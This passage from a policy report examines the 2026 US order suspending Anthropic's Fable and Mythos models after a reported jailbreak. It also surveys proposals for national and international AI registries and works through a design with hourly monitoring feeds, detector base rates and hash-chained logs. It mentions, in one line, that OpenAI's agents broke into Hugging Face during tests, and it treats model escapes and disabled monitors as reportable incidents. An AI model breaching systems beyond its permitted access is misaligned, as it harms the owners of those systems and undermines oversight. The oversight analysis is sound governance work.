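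Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Officials and the company could have used such a scale on 12 June to argue in more specific terms.

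### A withdrawal without a procedure

The order had the effect of a revocation, although no registration existed. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law on how federal agencies make decisions, requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the relevant facts and a chance to comply before suspending or withdrawing the licence. The exceptions are wilful violations and cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. An urgent suspension can still come with written reasons and a prompt hearing, which California offered Cruise.

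Anthropic couldn't rely on this rule because it held no licence for the government to suspend. It hadn't needed one before 12 June. Congress has also exempted decisions under the export control statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. Courts can still consider whether an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, and Legion argued that this order exceeded those powers.

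The calls on 12 June gave Anthropic some informal notice, but no published standard defined how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a suspension, and the letter alleged no specific violation. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. When it released Fable, the company had acknowledged that some jailbreaks would probably get through. A rule against any model that could be jailbroken would have barred every comparable model.

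Officials also gave reporters different reasons. Some cited the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported suspicions that a group linked to China had used Mythos. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June, an official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems. Anthropic could respond to the jailbreak with a better classifier and to the suspected Chinese access with stricter vetting of partners, but it could do little about the security of government systems. Without written reasons, the company couldn't know what would end the restriction.

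A narrower order might have been enough. The jailbreak concerned Fable, but the letter also cut off Mythos 5's approved users. Officials could have told Anthropic to send all of Fable's cybersecurity requests to a weaker model while it worked on the fault. The eventual remedy was a more precise version of that restriction. After the 18-day shutdown, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) also called for intermediate measures.

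### The case for speed and secrecy

If a jailbreak gives the public access to a powerful hacking tool, someone can post the method online within hours, whereas an ordinary regulation takes months to write. A detailed public explanation could also teach attackers the method. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, so officials had some reason to take a breach of Fable's safeguards seriously.

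These are good reasons to act first and keep the technique secret, but not to keep everything secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the department could have published the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it and whether other models might face the same treatment. Publishing this information would not have required disclosing the jailbreak. A temporary order could also expire after a fixed period unless officials justified an extension to a judge, who could examine classified evidence in private.

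### The charge of retaliation

Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February and March it had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models and had designated it a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

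Courts have split over the earlier measures. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled against the government in August. In September a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation under a different law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither ruling explains why officials imposed the export controls. The fault that Amazon reported gave them a motive unrelated to the dispute, but a published standard would have made it much easier to tell whether they had treated Anthropic like its competitors.

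The episode could also discourage companies from reporting jailbreaks to anyone but the developer. A day after Amazon reported a fault, the government forced Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion, to withdraw its best products. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked that their company had "snitched".

### A licensing system in practice?

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had planned an open launch and had limited it at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

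In early August the White House presented its voluntary framework to leading AI companies but did not publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term. During the review, developers would limit their own employees' access to a model and keep detailed logs of who used it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that small developers worry the process will favour the companies that helped shape it.

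The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also called the framework "de facto" licensing. The administration had shown with Fable that it could stop a model, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. But the system is less complete than a licensing law, because the framework does not oblige developers to submit models, and officials might lose if a developer challenged a refusal in court.

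The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to create that power, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional veto. Otherwise, it warns, a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model or hold back a company's release to help a competitor. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law. Bills on the subject were pending in Congress in late 2026.

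In October Emil Michael, the Defence Department official responsible for designing the federal incident-reporting process, threatened in an interview to use export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). A company can fail to cooperate without having a dangerous model, so controls used this way would not depend on the risk that was supposed to justify them.

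### Which models an authority can withdraw

Anthropic could obey the order within five hours because customers reached the models through computers that Anthropic or its cloud providers controlled. The same measures lose most of their effect once people have downloaded a model's weights:

| Measure | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all use | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |
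| Limit use to approved customers | The developer closes other accounts | Anyone with a copy can share it |
| Add a safety classifier | The developer applies it to every user | Users can leave it out |
| Investigate misuse | The developer checks its records | Only the person running the copy may have records |

A company cannot fully withdraw a model once others have downloaded its weights. In October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If researchers found a dangerous fault in Ergo, the US government could ask Amazon to take down the files and stop offering the model on its own servers, but Amazon could not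 recall the downloaded copies.

Authorities still have some control over very large models. Large 4's trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a user needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Many users will rent that hardware, and an authority could order cloud companies in its territory to stop running a particular model, but a criminal group or a foreign government with its own chips could keep running it.

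The last chance to prevent a dangerous release of downloadable weights therefore comes before publication. But the White House framework excludes open models, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework expressly avoids restricting them after release. This spares smaller developers a burden and lets anyone inspect and adapt the models. It also means that the government reviews only models it could still switch off after release.

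## Proposals for national and international AI registries

The US government had no law on AI registration when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although researchers had proposed one three years earlier. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, pointed out that governments knew only what developers chose to tell them about the most advanced models. Later proposals differ mainly on whether a registry should come with the power to stop a model and how governments could connect their registries.

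### The 2023 proposal

Hadfield, a legal scholar who advised OpenAI, and her co-authors proposed that each country keep a confidential register of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but not hand over the model or the data. In the United States, an office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register, perhaps starting under existing laws on export controls and sensitive information.

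The proposal would also make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration. A developer that filed inadequate or deceptive information would face penalties, at minimum removal from the register. Together, these rules would let officials end a model's lawful use only because of a bad filing, so a developer that honestly described a dangerous model could stay on the register.

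Hadfield and colleagues expected registration to separate scrupulous developers from those with something to hide. An unregistered model doesn't appear in the registry, so registration can do this only if officials have another way to find large models, such as records from companies that rent out computers.

### The 2024 design

McKernon and colleagues, who include Hadfield, worked out the idea in detail. Under their design, a developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

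- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of one)
- at least 10^12 parameters, the model's adjustable values, active while it runs
- at least 10^23 operations in training, if the developer trained it mainly on data about a high-risk field, or if tests show that it makes dangerous work in that field easier

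The high-risk fields include biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself. About 530 A100 chips could perform 10^23 operations in one week at the speed Heim and Koessler calculated for that chip, so even a small biology company could have to register. The other three numbers excluded every model released before 2024.

Registration would come before public release. US law often requires earlier registration in other industries: before clinical trials for drugs, before manufacture for pesticides, and from the design phase for nuclear plants. McKernon and colleagues accepted that an AI model could escape or leak during testing, but thought earlier registration would need far more government capacity. The incidents of 2026 weaken the case for waiting until release, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests.

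The developer would file the following information:

| Subject | Contents of the entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Legal and trade names, registration number, legal structure, address and emergency contact |
| Model | Names of the family and each version, release date, and status, such as on the market or recalled |
| Openness | The licence, and whether outsiders can obtain the weights, training data or source code |
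| Size | Total parameters, to within 10 percent, and the average number active in use |
| Compute | Operations used in training, including later refinement, to within 10 percent |
| Data | Number of tokens, to within 5 percent, and types of data, such as text or genetic sequences |
| Architecture | General type, number and types of layers, any external memory, and kinds of input and output |
| Hardware | Total capacity of the computers used, and the name of any cloud provider |
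| Security | Measures that protect the weights, training data and source code |
| Tests | Methods and results of any tests the developer ran, including successful attempts to get past safeguards |
| Uses | The main purpose, major other uses found during development, and links to public documentation |
| Monitoring | Safety indicators, the levels that trigger a response, and when the developer would tell the authorities |

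The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would leave out the locations of data centres, because these could help saboteurs. At first it would also leave out the sources of training data, because developers would resist disclosing them. It would not require any particular tests, so a developer that did little testing would have few results to report. McKernon and colleagues would add compulsory tests once reliable ones exist.

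New versions in a family would need a full entry if they exceeded the most capable earlier version by about 20 percent in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability. Otherwise, the developer would report only the new version's name. However, a developer could double a model's size without filing a full entry by releasing four versions, each 19 percent larger than the last. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full entry would close this gap. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family.

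The public could check whether a model was on the register but not read its entry. Developers could also display a digital certificate, like the padlock a browser shows for a secure website. Businesses that used an unregistered model would face fines, much as banks face penalties for failing to check their customers' identities. The fines would work best against companies that sell AI to phone makers or software firms and would hardly affect someone who runs downloaded weights at home.

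Verification is the weakest part of the design. The accuracy limit for compute refers to an independent assessment, but the design assigns nobody to carry one out. By contrast, US laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must register and name the people with access, and officials inspect the laboratories and run background checks. McKernon and colleagues want government staff to run the AI registry so that the government gains expertise, and those staff could eventually do similar inspections.

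### The federal reporting duty from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was a partial forerunner of such a registry. It required developers to tell the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. According to McKernon and colleagues, the reports had to cover current and planned training, the security of that work, who owned the model weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. As of September 2024, no model had crossed the 10^26 threshold.

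That month the Commerce Department proposed that developers report quarterly on their activities in the past quarter and their plans for the next six months. A developer that intended to start a large training run in May would have reported it around the turn of the year. McKernon and colleagues objected that quarterly filing would put constant pressure on developers and add little safety information, and they preferred updates twice a year. But the reported plans would have let officials learn of a model months before it existed, while under McKernon and colleagues' own registry they would learn of it only before release.

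President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never adopted the proposed rule. A registry created by law would be harder to abolish, because Congress would have to repeal the law.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal of 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would keep a public registry of developers. Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, with each higher tier also carrying the duties of those below it:

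| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, follow a published safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
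| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, a thousand times New York's daily penalty for failing to register. It also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable.

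The bill would license assessors but only register developers. An assessor could lose its licence if it stopped being independent of the AI industry, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified proved inadequately safe. In the last case, it could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This defence would give assessors a reason to record the problems they find, a reason the certifier of the PIP breast implants did not have.

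The registry may become less useful over time because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The compute needed for a given capability falls every year, so dangerous models will eventually need fewer than 10^26 operations, and only Congress could bring them under the law.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including its internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could request a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court.

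Anthropic received no such written reasons when the government restricted Fable. But a provisional order could have lasted longer than the 18-day shutdown. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They might still use export controls by citing another reason, such as suspected access by China.

The bill would also stop states from setting their own rules for AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal penalties, so states would keep some role if federal officials did little. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill went to two House committees on 23 July.

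### Other federal proposals

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), covers companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would include some companies that the FRONTIER Act might leave off its registry. The government would publish a catalogue of developers' safety frameworks and set binding minimum standards for them. Federal examiners would check compliance, as bank supervisors do at the largest banks.

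Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI had taken over their own research. The reports would include figures that an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power that AI systems used for autonomous work and the share of those systems' output that people reviewed. Developers would have to report a major change within four business days. This schedule comes from the rules for publicly listed companies. The reports would cover work inside a company that a registry of released models would miss.

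An emergency order under this plan would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If officials had issued the order against Fable and Mythos under this rule, they would have had to request an extension by 15 June or let it lapse. Developers would also have to state in advance, in their safety frameworks, when they must stop developing or offering a model. State laws could be stricter than the federal rules, and the plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

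Several other proposals in Congress use registration or reporting for narrower purposes:

- Office of Senator Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) calls for a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted AI agents, with rules that would let the agency quickly curtail those that violate consumers' trust.
- A bill from the Office of Senator Blackburn includes a registration requirement for foreign developers of AI systems and a public registry.
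- A House bill of 25 June would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would override state AI laws. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September.

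### Should the law regulate developers or models?

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it is better to regulate the developer than the model because a company's spending is a more reliable sign that it is at the frontier than the compute used for any one model. A new technique can make a small model very capable while keeping it below a compute threshold, but the company that invents the technique will probably still have spent a great deal on research. Regulating the company also covers models it never releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) adds that a system's abilities come from the model combined with computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets it plan and use tools. A review of the model alone could miss what the company can do with all three.

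The best argument against regulating only companies is that faults and remedies usually concern a particular model. In June 2026, for example, officials wanted to stop Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos, not the whole company. If a law regulates only companies, the authority may have to choose between stopping a whole business and doing nothing. A spending test also misses a small company that trains a specialised biology model, copies a larger model by distillation or obtains stolen weights.

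If a registry listed both developers and models, the law could assign the most demanding duties to companies based on their spending. It could also set a low compute threshold for models in fields such as biology, regardless of the developer's size.

### Does registration lead to licensing?

Critics of registries fear that a simple filing will gradually become a licence, and the proposals give them some grounds. Hadfield and colleagues call registration "an important foundational step" towards licensing where policymakers see a need for it. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a way to introduce excessive regulation, but they list licensing, restricted access to powerful models and compulsory off-switches among the measures it could support. China also introduced a simpler filing for algorithms before its licence-like filing for generative AI.

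However, the Fable case shows that a government can restrict models without a registry, and with fewer protections for the developer than a registration law could provide. A legislature can reduce the risk of drift by requiring officials to accept every complete filing and by putting any power to stop a model in a separate section, with its own standard of evidence and a right to appeal. The FRONTIER Act separates registration from its emergency powers. A later legislature could still change the law, but would have to do so openly.

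### Does registration favour large companies?

Large developers can afford lawyers and safety staff, and they may influence rules that smaller rivals must follow. Stan (2026) makes this objection in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, which discusses the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models. Large companies had read the framework, while open-source developers had largely been left out. The main problem there is secrecy, but a registration law would have public rules.

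The cost depends on which duties come with registration. The smallest company on the FRONTIER Act's registry would have spent $1 billion on AI in three years. If its yearly audit cost $5 million, three audits would cost 1.5 percent of that, while the registration form would cost very little. A rule that made every business check its AI supplier could do more harm to competition, because a cautious buyer might choose a famous company. McKernon and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the check to models above the registry's thresholds and letting buyers look them up online.

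### Three ways to organise registries internationally

A national registry can't reach a developer that trains and runs its model in another country. McKernon and colleagues still prefer national registries because governments can enforce them with fines, but they want common standards and more sharing of information between countries. Existing arrangements for nuclear material, aviation and medical devices suggest three ways to connect national systems:

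| Design | Who enters the data | Who checks the data | What happens to a state that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body that holds declarations | Governments, using filings from developers and data centres | International inspectors | It avoids inspection, but suppliers may refuse to sell it chips |
| Certification of whole countries | Developers, who file with their national regulator | National regulators, which an international body audits | Members restrict trade with it in AI products and chips |
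| Linked national registries | Developers, who file in each country | Each national authority | It misses shared reports, but its developers must still register where they sell |

### Declarations to a treaty body

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a country to make a bomb. Most of its database is open only to authorised staff and member states, since a public list could help thieves.

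Inspectors who check only declared sites can miss a secret nuclear programme. They uncovered Iraq's only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA then sought wider access to look for undeclared activity. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also can't compel a country to join. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Countries that sell nuclear technology normally refuse to supply states without full safeguards, but they made an exception for India in 2008.

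An AI treaty body would find it much harder to track models than plutonium, because copying a model leaves the original intact. It could count chips and data centres instead. Suppose a country declared 50,000 A100 chips and no training run above 10^26 operations. In a year those chips could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations, enough for five runs of that size, so inspectors could ask how the chips had been used. The country might truthfully answer that it had used them to serve customers, but inspectors would need usage records to check.

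This design would suit a treaty limiting the largest training runs, since each country would want proof that its rivals were complying. It would be a slow and expensive way to collect ordinary incident reports.

### Certification with trade consequences

In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies or models. Each country would license or supervise its own developers under common minimum standards, and the organisation would audit that oversight. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries and withhold advanced chips from those countries.

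Aviation has a similar arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and the United States separately assesses whether foreign aviation authorities meet its standards. In May 2021 the US regulator downgraded Mexico, so Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones. Mexico regained its full rating in September 2023. The downgrade put pressure on the Mexican government without grounding every airline. Members of an AI organisation could likewise freeze new chip sales before banning all sales.

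An advantage of this design is that developers' secrets stay with national regulators. But customs officers would struggle to tell whether a factory abroad had used an uncertified model to design its products, and AI that reaches customers over the internet doesn't pass through customs. Trade restrictions would also be much less effective against the United States or China than against a small country that wanted to attract developers with weak rules, because cutting off trade with either power would badly hurt the other members.

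### Linked national registries

Governments could start on the third design without a new treaty. Medical device regulators already work together on common rules for unique device identifiers and codes for incidents. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria for describing an event. Countries can use it while keeping their own laws.

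A linked system would also need to give each model the same identifier in every registry. If an agent broke into an Australian government portal and a similar one later attacked a French company, officials could see whether both used the same model, even if two companies sold it under different names.

McKernon and colleagues suggest going further with mutual recognition, under which one country's registration would satisfy another's requirements. This saves developers from filing twice, but it spreads mistakes, as when Australia relied on a British certifier's assessment of the ASR hip implant. Countries could limit this risk by accepting each other's records of basic facts, such as the developer's identity and the compute used, while judging safety tests for themselves.

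The ASR case also showed that other countries may not act on a shared warning. Linked AI registries could require each authority to reply to a warning within a fixed period, stating whether the model was available in its country and what the authority had decided to do. China could join such an exchange without changing its rules on political content, and other countries could join without adopting those rules.

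## A worked design: records, data feeds and graded penalties

The regimes and events described so far differ on every point that the designer of an AI registry has to settle:

| Case | What has an entry | Data the authority gets | When it gets them | What the public can see | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Factories and devices | Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions | Usually within 30 days | Most reports | Recalls |
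| EU medical devices | Companies, devices and certificates | Reports of serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days | Devices and certificates | Certificate restricted, suspended or withdrawn; recalls |
| US consumer products | Nothing | Companies' hazard reports and consumers' complaints | Within 24 hours for companies | Consumers' complaints | Fines and recalls |
| US nuclear reactors | Each reactor, through its licence | Live readings | After an alert | No live readings | Fines and loss of licence |
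| US power-station chimneys | Each generating unit | Hourly emissions | Every quarter | All hourly data | Automatic penalty for each missing allowance |
| US truck logs | Each device model and version | Drivers' logs | When an inspector asks | The list of devices | Removal from the list |
| US automated cars | Nothing nationally; states issue permits | Crash reports | Within 5 days or monthly | Most fields | Fines; permits limited or suspended |
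| China | Algorithms and AI services | Test results and company documents | Around launch | Names and filing numbers | Correction, suspension, cancelled filing |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems and the most capable models | Entries and reports of serious incidents | Before sale; 2 to 15 days after an incident | Most entries, no incident reports | Restriction, withdrawal, recall, fines |
| New York | Large frontier developers | Contacts, incident reports and risk summaries | Within 72 hours of finding an incident | Developers' names | Fines |
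| Fable and Mythos order | Nothing | Nothing by law | After a tip from Amazon | No official reasons | Export licence requirement |

In every case, the authority depends on companies for much of its information. Even the chimney monitors belong to the power stations. When a company concealed a problem, the authority often learned of it from someone the company didn't control, such as the surgeons who noticed ruptured PIP breast implants or the agency that told California about the Cruise video. In almost all of these systems, companies send data only when a deadline, a request or an event prompts them to.

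The regimes differ most in what the public can see and what the authority can do after a violation. The US environmental agency publishes every hourly chimney reading, while New York keeps AI developers' incident reports secret. New York can only fine a developer, whereas California can limit a robotaxi fleet's size, area or speed. Rules also differ on how much must go wrong before a company has to report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared 27 provisions on serious AI incidents and found that, under South Korea's guidance for financial firms, a concern that an incident may occur is enough.

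### A registry entry for an invented model

Tarn Systems, its model Tarn 4 and the authority in the design below are invented, and figures without a named source are assumptions. In this example, customers use Tarn 4 through computers that the company controls. The model can work as an agent that browses the web and makes payments. The law bans anyone from operating a model of its size without a registry entry.

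| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | TARN-4-0017, the same in every country's registry | Public |
| Developer | Tarn Systems | Public |
| Status | Registered, no restrictions | Public |
| Current version | 4.2, since 1 March | Public |
| Access | Hosted only; weights not released | Public |
| Functions | Text, code, web browsing, payments | Public |
| Registered limits | A user approves every payment above $100 | Public |
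| Fallback | Tarn 3, tested and ready to take over | Public |
| Products built on it | 412 products, with a contact for each | Authority |
| Training compute | 4 × 10^26 operations, to within 10 percent | Authority |
| Safety tests | Methods, results and name of the outside tester | Summary public, details for authority |
| Monitoring | Measured rates of missed events and false alarms | Authority |
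| Second record keeper | The cloud company that carries the agents' traffic | Authority |
| Emergency contact | A duty officer who answers day and night | Authority |

Several fields are additions to the entry that McKernon and colleagues proposed. One is the registered limits, which give officials something more specific to check than a general promise that the model is safe. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless it names the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would show whether it is true, and who writes those records. Tarn would therefore also have to file the exact wording of its payment rule and state where it records approvals.

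### Three levels of data

| Level | Contents | When the authority gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous feed | Number of interactions, blocked requests by type, agents running, alerts, current version, outages of the model and its monitors | Every hour, automatically |
| Incident file | What happened, the systems affected, the model version, the relevant log entries, and whether the agent is still running | Within 72 hours, with updates |
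| Full logs | Conversations, agents' actions, approvals and monitor alerts | Only during an inspection; Tarn keeps them for 12 months |

The hourly feed lets officials see that alerts have doubled since an update, or that a monitor was off overnight. It contains no conversations. An unexplained gap in the feed counts as an incident, for the same reason that power stations must enter unfavourable values for missing emissions data.

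An incident file opens after an observable event, such as an escape, a disabled monitor or a breach of a registered limit. Tarn's customers can also report events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests this combination of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the companies and people who use their models.

The authority publishes monthly totals and describes how it responded, because a reporting channel might exist for years without anyone reading the reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries' rules, treats published records of how officials handled specific incidents as a separate criterion from whether a reporting channel exists.

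### Why Tarn doesn't send everything

Suppose Tarn 4 handles 1 billion interactions a day. That is a modest assumption for a leading model, since ChatGPT's users were already sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Of the billion interactions, 1,000 are reportable. The authority receives all the logs and runs a detector that catches 90 percent of reportable interactions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

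| | Reportable | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999,999 | 1,000,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,101 |
| All interactions | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Only about one alert in 1,100 is true. If checking an alert takes five minutes, the authority needs more than 10,000 people working eight hours every day. Catching all 1,000 real cases would hardly help, because the detector would still raise a million false alarms. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless interaction in 1.1 million.

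A laboratory test can hide this problem. With 1,000 reportable and 1,000 harmless examples, the same detector would raise 900 true alerts and one false one, so 99.9 percent of its alerts would be correct. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, therefore also calculates how many flags would be correct if harmful messages were rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) does the same for AI models that look for false citations. If 2 percent of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. That 2 percent rate is 20,000 times the rate of reportable interactions with Tarn 4.

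Tarn can reduce the number of alerts by running a second check before it reports anything. If the second detector has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, 810 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones remain, which 19 people could review in a day. The number of missed events rises from 100 to 190. However, an unusual but harmless conversation may well confuse both detectors, so more false alarms would get through.

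Even 810 confirmed events a day would come to about 296,000 a year, 31 times the number of automated-driving reports that US regulators expect. Tarn should therefore file one report for each cause and state how many events it covers.

Automated reports have already flooded one body that acts much like an authority. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of suspected child sexual abuse for the US police. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, Amazon's AI services sent it more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 about material in AI training data, without any usable information about offenders or victims. Bloomberg's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reported that all of Amazon's businesses together sent 64,195 in 2024.

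The flood of reports also made public statistics misleading. A commentary by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, explained that Amazon's software had matched training data against a database of known images, but readers could assume that the AI-related reports concerned images made by AI. Amazon's reports improved in early 2026, so a body that receives reports can get better ones if it tells companies what is missing.

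Storage is a much smaller problem than false alarms. If the average interaction takes 20 kilobytes, Tarn 4 produces 20 terabytes of logs a day and 7,300 terabytes a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing a full year's logs costs about $146,000 a month, which a frontier developer can easily afford. An hourly feed of 10 kilobytes totals only 240 kilobytes a day.

Protecting the logs against undetected changes also takes little storage and computing time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports tests of a prototype that adds about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds to each recorded event. At one event per interaction, a billion interactions a day would add 512 gigabytes of data and roughly 13 hours of processing, which several machines could share. If an agent took a hundred actions in each interaction, both figures would be a hundred times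 larger.

### A hash chain with three entries

A tamper-evident log uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code. In a hash chain, each entry's code depends on both the entry's content and the previous entry's code.

A simple rule can show how this works. Multiply the previous code by 31, add 17 times the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from zero:

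| Entry | Event | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens account 12 | 31 × 0 + 17 × 12 = 204 | 204 |
| 2 | The agent pays $400 | 31 × 204 + 17 × 400 = 13,124 | 124 |
| 3 | The agent closes account 12 | 31 × 124 + 17 × 12 = 4,048 | 048 |

Tarn sends the final code, 048, to the authority that evening. Suppose an employee later wants to hide the size of the payment:

1. The employee changes $400 to $40 in the second entry.
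2. An inspector recalculates that entry and gets 7,004, which gives the code 004. The log still has 124, so the change is obvious.
3. A more careful employee also replaces 124 with 004 and recalculates the third entry, which becomes 328. The log is now consistent.
4. The inspector compares 328 with the 048 that the authority received on the day, and discovers the change.

The last step works only because the authority has its own copy of the final code. Without it, someone with full control of the log could rewrite all of it undetected, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out. The three-digit rule is far too weak for real use, because a payment of $1,400 would give the same code as one of $400. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make finding such a match practically impossible.

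Tarn can delete private data without breaking the hash chain. It can store a conversation separately, put only its hash in the chain, and erase the text when the retention period ends. Inspectors can still see that an event took place and what the system decided.

Tarn can also encrypt each event with a separate key. Under the scheme Bindschaedler and colleagues describe, an inspector investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the other events. This protection is lost if the authority demands the master key, so the law would have to limit when it may do so.

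### Events that nobody recorded

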